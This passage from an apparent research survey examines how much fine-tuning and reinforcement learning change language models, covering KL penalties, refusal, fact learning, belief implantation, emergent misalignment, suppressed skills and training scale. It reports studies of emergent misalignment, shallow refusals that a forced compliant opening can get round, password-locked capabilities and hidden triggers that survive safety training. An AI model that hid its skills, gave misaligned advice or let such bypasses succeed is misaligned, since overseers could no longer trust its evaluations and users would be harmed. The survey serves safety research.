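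Longer training runs also tend to repeat problems more. Yue and colleagues trained their model on each problem about 29 times, and Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained theirs on each about 20 times. In both runs, accuracy on new problems had nearly stopped rising well before the end. A run of the same length on a much larger and more varied set of problems might lose less, because fewer updates would go to problems the model already solves reliably. To separate the effects of length and repetition, researchers would have to keep the number of rollouts fixed and vary only the number of distinct problems.

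## Trials of particular behaviours: format, facts, character and hidden skills

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Developers also fine-tune models to change how they write, which requests they refuse, what they state as fact and how they treat people. Researchers have mostly studied these behaviours using supervised fine-tuning without a KL penalty. When this works, it shows that a network can learn the behaviour from examples, but reinforcement learning might never sample the behaviour and so never reward it. The fine-tuned model may also have moved further from the original than a KL penalty would allow. If we know how often a behaviour occurred before and after training, we can calculate the smallest KL divergence that the change required.

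### Format and instruction following

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned a pre-trained model into a strong instruction-following assistant with 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Their paper, *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Later evidence is mixed. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites findings that supervised fine-tuning mainly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens. But *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) cites a study in which performance kept improving with more post-training data, and argues that reasoning may be less superficial than style.

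The hypothesis is hard to test because it doesn't specify how little training counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. Under this measure, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if the program can use a pre-trained model. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones and treated their lengths as upper limits on the shortest length. The programs contained prompts, training examples or small sets of LoRA weights.

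They compressed the prompts and examples using the model itself. A token that the model gives a probability of 1 in 2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. Examples that resemble what the model would write anyway therefore add little to the compressed length.

Without adaptation, the three pre-trained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K's maths word problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Following instructions precisely took more information. The models needed slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores on IFEval, a test in which software checks whether a response obeys its instructions. A randomly initialised version of Olmo3 7B never exceeded 1.1% on GSM8K with any program tried, while the pre-trained version reached 67.6%. This is good evidence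 that the ability to solve these problems came from pre-training.

Ordinary post-training also did more than make existing performance easier to reach. The best GSM8K score found for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4% before post-training and 82.8% after. None of the programs that adapted the pre-trained version closed that gap, although some were gigabytes long. However, the post-training data included the GSM8K and IFEval training sets, which may explain part of the difference.

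A short program doesn't by itself show that the model already had the behaviour. One sentence can specify a new rule, such as reading every plus sign as a times sign. A short program can also cause a large drift. "Answer in French" is only a few bytes long but changes almost every token of the response.

Changing a format can still incur only a small KL penalty. Raising the share of responses that use a certain layout from 5% to 95% takes a KL divergence of at least 2.65 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalty can be as little as 0.27, against a reward of 1. Preference training relied heavily on such changes in both the larger and the smaller model that Ferrao and colleagues trained. Switching off the changes to style features raised the larger model's loss from 2.46 to 3.21, while doing the same for features of honesty, safety and ethics raised it to 2.67.

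### Refusal

The first few words of a reply usually show whether it is a refusal. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, removed refusals from a dataset by searching the first ten words of each reply for terms such as "sorry" and "cannot". They acknowledge that a language model would probably have filtered more accurately.

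Training can therefore make a model refuse by changing very few token probabilities. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 5% of the time, and training raises this to 99%. This is a KL divergence of about 2.9 nats, and it can come entirely from changes to the opening. If it does, the text after any given opening has the same probabilities as before, so a user who can force the reply to begin with "Sure, here is how" is as likely to get a harmful answer as with the original model. Such a refusal is shallow, meaning that it depends on the first few tokens.

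The KL penalty doesn't favour this outcome. Suppose the original model declines 0.1% of the time after a compliant opening. With a reward of 1 for declining and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would decline about 96% of the time after the same opening. But real training is unlikely to reach this optimum. Once nearly every rollout begins with a refusal, training has few chances to reward the model for declining after a compliant opening. Supervised fine-tuning has the same problem if every example begins with a refusal. Adding examples that begin compliantly and then decline would help.

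*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related hypothesis, that safety gains come from small changes in the directions that determine a model's decisions. It also cites work showing that developers can quickly restore a model's safety after malicious fine-tuning. Both points suggest that refusal needs only a small adjustment, but a change to a few output tokens may depend on a lot of computation. To refuse only harmful requests, a model has to distinguish them from harmless ones, and Minder and colleagues found features in a chat model that seem to make this distinction.

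### Learning new facts

Facts are a useful test because fine-tuning can supply information that pre-training could not have contained. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a base model, PaLM 2-S, on short factual questions. To find out what it already knew, they asked each question with ten prompts, recording the most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classified a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. If we treat the answers as independent, we can be 95% confident that the model's success rate on such a fact was below about 1.8%.

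The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned them all, but its answers to other questions had become less accurate. The researchers fitted a simple equation to test accuracy:

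accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the whole training set. If half the training set consists of unknown facts, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 points. When every training fact was unknown, the damage was severe. Accuracy on questions the model had known well fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

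*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible reason. After a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to give that answer even in unrelated contexts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the similarity between new and old facts matters. New facts about invented entities with realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena, damaged the model's knowledge of similar real entities. Facts about random identifiers did almost no damage, even a million of them, so a simple lack of storage space can't explain the forgetting.

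Kaplan and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it about 95% of the unknown facts but lowered its accuracy on other known facts from a peak of 93% to 78%. In another run, they first trained the model for one pass on known facts only, then used that version as the reference model for the KL penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on other known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. Penalties on changes to the weights protected the old facts much less well.

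A penalty that makes rare behaviour hard to reach in reinforcement learning can thus allow supervised training to teach facts the model didn't know. For a single training answer *a*, and leaving out a temperature adjustment that Kaplan and colleagues used, the objective is to minimise

−ln q(a) + λ KL(p₀ ‖ q).

The optimal probability of the answer is

q(a) = [1 + λp₀(a)] / (1 + λ).

At their setting of λ = 1, this probability is at least 50%, however improbable the answer was originally, because the supervised loss grows without limit as the probability of the training answer approaches zero. In reinforcement learning, a right answer earns only a fixed reward. Their penalty also uses the opposite direction of KL divergence from the usual one in RLHF. So a result about KL-penalised supervised fine-tuning doesn't carry over directly to KL-penalised reinforcement learning, even if the coefficients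 match.

Learning a fact may not require a new feature. Fine-tuning supplies the right answer, and the model may be able to represent the link between a name and a country with features it already has.

### Implanting a belief with many documents

Fine-tuning teaches a claim much more effectively when the training data presents it in many different ways. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, generated about 40,000 documents for each false claim (about 500 tokens each, 20 million in total), including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture with LoRA, using the ordinary next-token loss. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, each fact appeared as one short question, repeated at most 50 times.

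The researchers implanted 24 claims, from plausible news events to a law of gravity with the wrong exponent. One claim, that professionals bake cakes at 450°F, resembled the false baking claim in Kassem and colleagues' experiments. After training, the models applied most of the implanted claims in tasks that didn't mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven. They usually kept to the claims when the researchers told them to check for false training, or when another model argued against them for four turns. The least plausible claims were less robust. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

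Tests of the model's internals gave similar results. On a smaller Llama model, the researchers trained linear classifiers to separate true statements from false ones. The classifiers labelled most of the implanted claims as false, but not the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims labelled as false, since synthetic documents also differ from ordinary web text in other ways, such as containing more words that express surprise.

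Using more documents helped up to a point. Models typically began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and further documents helped with the least plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues varied how many different prompts they used to generate the documents, while keeping the number of documents fixed at 40,000. Greater variety hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirectly related tasks. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference.

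Variety probably matters because of how updates accumulate. Suppose 40,000 documents come in 100 kinds, with 400 of each. A weight change that helps predict only one kind gets support from 400 documents, but a change that encodes the claim itself gets support from all 40,000. If all the documents are of one kind, both changes get the same support, and the model may learn the wording without learning when the claim is relevant. More documents also allow more updates, which an implausible claim needs because the model initially gives it little probability. In the experiments, the original model's log-probability for the false option predicted how well implantation worked, with an R² near 0.6 on most tests.

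These experiments show that fine-tuning can teach a model a new claim and make the model use it widely, at least when the claim doesn't contradict basic knowledge. They don't show that brief RLHF or RLVR would do the same, because neither provides thousands of varied texts that state the claim. The update can be very restricted, however. A rank-one LoRA adapter implanted claims well after ten passes through the documents, though not after one.

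### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour broadly. They used about 6,000 examples to train models to write code with hidden security flaws, then asked them questions unrelated to code. Some answers were racist or suggested self-harm. The effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o and much weaker in smaller Qwen models. Later experiments with other data produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and even with rank-one updates to only a few layers.

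Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They repeated each run with a KL penalty on the training data, using a coefficient of 0.1. The table gives the share of coherent answers that an AI judge rated as clearly misaligned. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same subject as training, no penalty | Same subject as training, KL penalty |
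|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions by about 90%, although it applied only to training prompts. It reduced the trained behaviour by only 31% to 62%. Before training, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of general questions. Raising that to 26% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.3 nats per response, which even a fairly tight penalty would allow if misaligned answers earned enough reward. A small total drift therefore doesn't rule out a serious change of character. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that the protection is fragile, because a little further training without the penalty lets the misalignment spread.

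The same penalty prevented the model from learning algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% on such problems, while the penalised model stayed at its original score of 0% or 1%. This is surprising, because at λ = 0.1 the formula above would give each new token a probability of at least 91%. With the KL divergence in the other direction, a token with an original probability of one in a million would still reach about 69%. The failure may come from how the training code scaled the penalty, or from training that stopped far from the optimum.

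The penalty did no harm on questions about Faroese texts, where the model's exact-match score rose from zero to 41.6% without it and to 44.6% with it. Kaczér and colleagues treat this as a task that requires substantial new knowledge. But the answers are phrases from the text supplied with each question, so the initial score of zero may reflect a failure to answer in the required form. Kaczér and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, where a KL coefficient of 0.1 lowered final accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%.

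### A penalty on alignment data

*Selective Generalization* applied the KL penalty to separate examples of good behaviour, which left the model free to change on the training task. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medicine, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses as alignment data. Mixing these examples into the training data made the model behave slightly worse on general questions. Giving them more weight improved its behaviour but weakened learning of the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples and preference training on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers both gave better trade-offs. Training longer with the KL penalty improved its trade-off further.

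The KL penalty may work better than mixing partly because it starts at its minimum. Before the model has changed, the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero, whereas the supervised loss on a response written by someone else already pushes the model towards that person's wording. The penalty also compares the probabilities of every possible next token, so each example gives more information about how the original model behaves.

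A second experiment produced sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) from data with no wrong statements. The researchers trained Gemma-2b-it on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some, the user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation. The model improved at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine. A KL penalty on examples that corrected false claims about capitals looked promising, but results varied widely across six runs. Alignment data protected best against misbehaviour on subjects similar to its own, so a small dataset can leave much of the model's behaviour unprotected.

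### Selecting a character or making one

Several groups have searched for the cause of emergent misalignment inside the models. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders on GPT-4o and found a few "persona" features that account for the misalignment. Strengthening these features in the original model produced misaligned behaviour, and suppressing them in the fine-tuned model reduced it. Chen and colleagues (2025) derived similar directions by comparing a model's activations under "evil" and helpful system prompts. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a broadly misaligned solution is more stable and requires a smaller change to the weights than one confined to the training subject.

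On this account, pre-training teaches the model to imitate many kinds of people, and narrow training on bad advice makes it act more like someone who would give it. The original model's response to the persona features and the success of very small updates both support this. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that there isn't one general evil character. They fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on four kinds of data and measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training prompts in the original model's activations. Prompts nearer the training data produced more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm.

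Kernel theory suggests something similar, since an update should affect inputs that the model already processes like the training examples. But the correlation overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result.

The form of the training data also mattered. Rewriting harmful medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 52.5%. In one Olmo model, the direction derived from medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the one from financial advice but −0.04 with the one from insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the medically trained model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. At least in this model, training on medical advice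 and training on insecure code didn't produce misalignment through the same direction.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with an instruction to act evil. Under the instruction, harmfulness showed almost no correlation with distance on average, which they take as evidence that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona. But the results differed greatly between the four models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. In Gemma, the two correlations had opposite signs. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out a persona account for every model.

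The instruction alone made the untrained models' answers more harmful on average (50 out of 100) than fine-tuning did (28). The models could clearly produce the harmful conduct before training, so producing it counts as elicitation. Fine-tuning changed when the models behaved this way without being asked. That pattern may be new even if the conduct isn't, and it depends on the training data as well as on any character learned in pre-training.

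*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about persona accounts. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but this effect depended largely on differences in response length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment.

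### Restoring a suppressed skill

To measure how much training elicitation needs, researchers can hide a skill they know a model has and then try to restore it. Typically, they train the model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password, then fine-tune it on a few good answers to prompts without the password. A few demonstrations often restore much of the skill, even on questions unlike the demonstrations. Jain and colleagues ran similar experiments, in which brief retraining partly restored a suppressed skill in small models.

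A few demonstrations contain too little information to teach a complex skill from scratch. If a model predicts the tokens well enough to encode each one in a single bit, five worked solutions of 200 tokens each contain only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. A model that solves many different problems after such training must already have had most of what the skill requires. Researchers can check this by training a model that never had the skill on the same demonstrations.

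Training that needs little data can still require a large drift from the original model if suppression has made the skill very rare. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model samples, so a run that fails to bring out such a skill is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Deliberately hidden skills may be easier to restore than skills that a model has never used reliably, because suppression may leave the underlying computation almost intact.

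### Long-range goals

Most tests of character assess single replies. Kaczér and colleagues used eight questions in three formats each, and Li and colleagues used individual prompts from a public chat dataset. A model that often says it wants power has shown a trait in conversation, but to pursue power as an aim, it would have to take useful steps towards gaining power across different tasks, including tasks that don't mention power.

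The rate of misaligned answers is weak evidence about such persistence. Suppose a model acts on a harmful aim in 26% of its decisions. If the decisions are independent, it will act on the aim ten times in a row in only about one in 700,000 ten-decision episodes. If instead the aim is either present or absent for a whole episode, it will do so in 26% of episodes. A test that scores one reply at a time can't distinguish these cases.

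The closest evidence in the experiments above comes from implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues' models relied on implanted false claims when using tools, in tasks very unlike the training documents. This shows that information from fine-tuning can affect actions across tasks, but a belief, such as one about oven temperatures, isn't an aim. The researchers note that they didn't test values or larger systems of belief.

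Kaczér and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents trained for reward in text-based games became more power-seeking as training went on, and others in which hidden triggers survived later safety training. In the games, power-seeking could help an agent score. The trigger experiments show that a conditional behaviour can persist through further training, but this is different from planning towards an outcome.

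A low average KL divergence per step wouldn't rule out a new aim, since the aim might change only a few decisions in a long task. To test for one directly, researchers could give a briefly trained model a series of unrelated tasks, with occasional chances to advance the aim by giving something else up. They could then compare it with the original model instructed to pursue the same aim. If the original does equally well, training needed to supply only the aim, since the original could already plan.

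The table orders the behaviours roughly by how little training they have needed.

| Behaviour | Typical amount of training | Likely mechanism | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a suppressed skill | A few demonstrations | Removes a small change that blocked a surviving skill | Strong for deliberate suppression, weaker for skills never used reliably |
| Format, tone and instruction following | A short prompt to about 1,000 examples; more for precise instructions | Selects among styles learned in pre-training | Strong for style, moderate for precise instruction following |
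| Refusal | Varies with how many kinds of request it must cover | Changes the opening of the response, using features that detect harmful requests | Moderate |
| Broad misalignment | About 5,000 to 6,000 narrow examples | Brings out conduct that a prompt can also produce, in contexts that depend on the data | Strong that it occurs, mixed on the role of a persona |
| Isolated new facts | One short question per fact, over many passes | Adds associations, which interfere with similar old ones | Strong |
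| Beliefs used across tasks | 2,000 to 40,000 varied documents per claim | Adds information and links it to many contexts | Strong for plausible claims, weak for implausible ones |
| Long-range goals | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |

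## Training as practised: how constrained and how brief it is

Many of the experiments described so far used no KL penalty, and neither did several of the largest RLVR runs. RLHF usually includes one. The two conditions in the original claim, a tight constraint and a short run, therefore hold for only some current training.

### From dialogue agents to unpenalised runs

The penalised objective comes from control theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and credits Ziegler and colleagues with bringing it to language-model fine-tuning in 2019. According to Lambert, researchers applied such a penalty to dialogue agents well before large language models became popular. OpenAI added a second restraint when training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. It mixed the ordinary pre-training loss into the RLHF objective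 because scores on public language benchmarks had fallen. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty in 2026.

Developers have less reason to keep the KL penalty in RLVR. A reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data, so a model that drifts far enough can earn high scores for nonsense. A program that checks answers can have loopholes, but it doesn't become less accurate as the writing changes. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare reinforcement learning recipes. They started from GRPO with no KL term, which they describe as "in line with large-scale training reports", citing those for Magistral and MiniMax-M1.

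*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on two large models for coding and other agent tasks, describes an objective that has no KL term either and relies on clipping instead. At the start of the run, a token counts towards an update only if its current probability is between 0.2 and 5 times what it was when the model sampled it. The sampled responses are at most four updates old, so clipping compares the model with a recent version of itself. This slows the model's drift from its starting point but doesn't limit the total. For example, four fivefold increases would raise a token's probability from 0.1% to 62.5%.

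The reinforcement learning experiments above that keep the penalty use coefficients from 0.001 to 5. If the penalty applied to whole responses, a drift of 5 nats would subtract between 0.005 and 25 from the reward, where a right answer adds 1.

### The penalty that the program applies

Even a stated coefficient can be misleading, because training programs apply the KL penalty in different ways. Computing the KL divergence over all possible responses is intractable, so programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studies two common estimators. The simpler one is ln(q/p₀) for each sampled token. The other is p₀/q − 1 − ln(p₀/q), which has the same average but varies less. A program can subtract either estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. The two methods are not equivalent, because differentiating the estimate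 leaves out how a weight change affects which responses the model samples.

Only the simpler estimator in the reward, out of the four combinations, gives the correct gradient on average. With the simpler estimator in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages zero, so it doesn't systematically pull the model back, however large β is. GRPO popularised putting the second estimator in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this doesn't optimise the stated objective, and their formula for the gradient matches that of KL(p₀ ‖ q), the divergence in the opposite direction, taken token by token.

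The direction of the KL penalty matters greatly for rare behaviour. Suppose success depends on one token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability, success earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. The optimal success rate is 2.2% under the usual penalty but about 1 − β, or 90%, under the reversed one, because KL(p₀ ‖ q) mainly penalises giving up what the reference model usually does and adds almost no penalty for making a rare token common. Many GRPO runs with a nominal KL penalty may therefore lack the ceiling that the closed-form optimum predicts, which would leave sampling as the main obstacle.

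Shah and colleagues also trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The combination with the correct gradient gave better results on mathematics and on other tasks. GRPO's version was stable, while the other two made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

### Short steps that add up

KL divergence is not a true distance, so a model trained in several stages can end up much further from the base model than the sum of its drifts at each stage. Suppose each stage can drift 0.5 nats from the model that the previous stage produced. On the mathematics problem that the base model solves once in a thousand tries, the first stage can raise the success rate to 13%, the second to 55% and the third to 98%. The three drifts add up to 1.5 nats, but the final model is 6.6 nats from the base model.

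Chains of this kind are common. Lambert says the reference model can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, and the ProRL recipe resets it during the run. In the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes modern post-training as many rounds of generating new responses, scoring them and training on the results.

### RL's Razor

With β at zero, the objective has no term for the base model, and all distributions over correct responses score equally well. The algorithm then determines which one training reaches. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards the one nearest to the starting model, so the model stays relatively close even without a penalty.

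"RL's Razor" compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. It fine-tunes Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. None of the reinforcement learning runs had a KL penalty. The paper trains dozens of models with SFT and GRPO at different settings, then compares the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and performance on unrelated benchmarks. GRPO left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

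To find out why, they ran a smaller test. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for any even digit, so many solutions were perfect. The loss of accuracy on clothing followed a single curve for both methods when plotted against KL(p₀ ‖ q) on the digit task, with an R² of 0.96. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted the loss much less well, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the relationship between KL and lost accuracy had an R² of 0.71.

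Two further experiments suggest that the distribution a model learns matters more than the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which fully correct labelling was closest to the original model, and SFT on it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. On the chemistry questions, sampling answers from the model and training it only on the correct ones gave results like GRPO's, while an offline method that also penalised wrong answers gave results like SFT's. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from on-policy sampling rather than from penalising wrong answers.

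Sampling from a model and keeping only the correct responses gives the always-correct distribution nearest to that model in KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the nearest always-correct policy that the model family can represent. The penalised optimum also approaches this policy as β approaches zero. In the ideal case, then, training without the penalty reaches the same limit and still only reweights the base model's correct responses.

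The sparse weight updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found in RLVR may be an artifact of the usual 16-bit format, which rounds very small changes to zero. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, they got the same performance with no sparsity.

### Nearest can still be far

RL's Razor is a claim about avoiding unnecessary drift, and it doesn't limit the drift that a difficult task requires. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, even the nearest policy that always solves it is 6.9 nats from the base model.

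The theorem assumes a reward of 0 or 1 and a convex family of policies, so a model that can represent two policies can also represent any mixture of them. Neural networks generally don't satisfy the convexity assumption. The nearest policy that solves the task would also keep correct responses in their original proportions, whereas in the *Echo Chamber* experiments one kind of solution displaced the others. If two formats are equally common among correct answers and one disappears, the model has moved ln 2, or 0.69 nats, further from the original model than it needed to.

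*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives the general formula. Let z be the base success rate and α the trained one, and write + and − for a distribution restricted to correct and incorrect responses. Then

KL(q ‖ p₀) = α ln(α/z) + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(1 − z)] + α KL(q⁺ ‖ p₀⁺) + (1 − α) KL(q⁻ ‖ p₀⁻).

The first two terms are unavoidable for a given improvement, and the last two measure the excess. The paper applies this to on-policy self-distillation, in which a model samples its own responses but learns from a teacher's target for each token. These targets can pull the model away from the nearest solution, so on-policy sampling alone isn't enough.

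Large runs are often not fully on-policy. To keep their hardware busy, developers let some machines generate responses while others update the model, so the responses come from slightly older versions of the model. Khatri and colleagues got their best results when updates could run up to eight steps ahead of generation. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study this kind of training, and they say the behaviour of frontier-scale models is unknown. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can stabilise such training, so some developers may have dropped the penalty where it would be most useful.

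Forgetting doesn't always track distance, either. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models with almost identical drift (0.01093 and 0.01092), but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. It measured drift with a different statistic, so the result doesn't directly contradict the KL relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds in a simplified setting that SFT can forget less than reinforcement learning if the initial policy has a single peak. Reinforcement learning forgets less if the policy has several peaks, which the paper describes as closer to a language model.

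### A penalty only among correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty limits improvement as well as unwanted drift, because it discourages moving probability from wrong answers to right ones. In August 2026, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposed a selective version called CoKL. It discards incorrect responses from both the original and fine-tuned models and penalises only KL(p₀⁺ ‖ q⁺), the change in the distribution of correct responses.

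Suppose the base model succeeds 30% of the time with one format and 20% with another. A trained model that always succeeds and uses the formats in a 60:40 ratio incurs no penalty, but a model that almost never uses the second format incurs a large penalty. The paper proves that for any β above zero, the optimal policy is always correct and keeps the original proportions.

In the main experiment, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained first on mathematics and then on general chat. On the scale below, 100 is the mathematics score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a penalty.

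| Penalty during chat training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, KL(q ‖ p₀) | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Reversed, KL(p₀ ‖ q) | 71 | 73 | 45 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 |

With the ordinary penalty, the largest model lost more than four times as much mathematical performance as it did with no penalty. The scale does not show how large the losses were in absolute terms, and the unpenalised loss in the largest model may have been small. CoKL beat the reversed penalty by only one or two points, so most of its advantage over the ordinary penalty seems to come from the direction of the divergence. CoKL also allowed slightly more progress on chat.

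CoKL leaves out prompts on which the reference model produced no correct response, so it can protect only what that model already does correctly. It therefore doesn't prevent training from adding abilities or keep the model's incorrect responses close to familiar ones.

### How brief is brief?

Researchers most often cite the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek's own paper, put this training at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used in pre-training. They also report that the computation used for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) repeats these numbers in almost the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation. The tenfold increases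 don't show how much computation these models used for reinforcement learning relative to pre-training. If o1's share had been 3.75%, a tenfold rise with the same pre-training would have brought o3's to 37.5%, but neither paper gives o1's share.

A reinforcement learning run can have few steps and still process many tokens. In Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a timeline of the run covers 30 steps, each using about 25,000 responses and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. That adds up to some 750,000 responses and about 80 to 110 billion tokens, or roughly 0.3% of the 30 trillion tokens in pre-training. The token count understates the share of computation, because updating the model accounted for only 43.5% of the cost of reinforcement learning. Generating and grading responses made up the rest. Xiaomi puts the total cost at $2.6 million.

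Khatri and colleagues' longest run lasted 7,400 steps, which they say is 3.5 times as long as ProRL. If it used their standard batch of 48 problems with 16 responses each, the model trained on about 5.7 million responses but went through its 52,000 problems only about seven times. The runs by Yue and colleagues repeated each problem far more, about 29 times.

Performance in these runs followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off at a ceiling that depended on the training recipe. Computing the final layer's scores at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of held-out problems solved per attempt. A plateau in one run is therefore weak evidence that training has exhausted what the base model can do. But the curve tracks average success, so it doesn't show whether training elicited existing capabilities or created new ones.

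Theory offers no firm prediction about how reinforcement learning's share of training computation will change. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes from experiments on small models that this share should grow as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a much simplified model of training, in which pre-training always gets the most computation and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls.

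### Which stage deserves the credit

To credit a frontier model's achievement to reinforcement learning, we need to know what the model could do just before that stage. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro improved from 58.4% to 72.6% during reinforcement learning. We can attribute this gain to that stage because Xiaomi published scores along the way. The starting score reflects pre-training, a mid-training stage that included examples of agents at work, and a short SFT stage. After reinforcement learning, Xiaomi also trained the model to imitate several specialised teachers, so the finished model's score alone wouldn't show how much each stage contributed.

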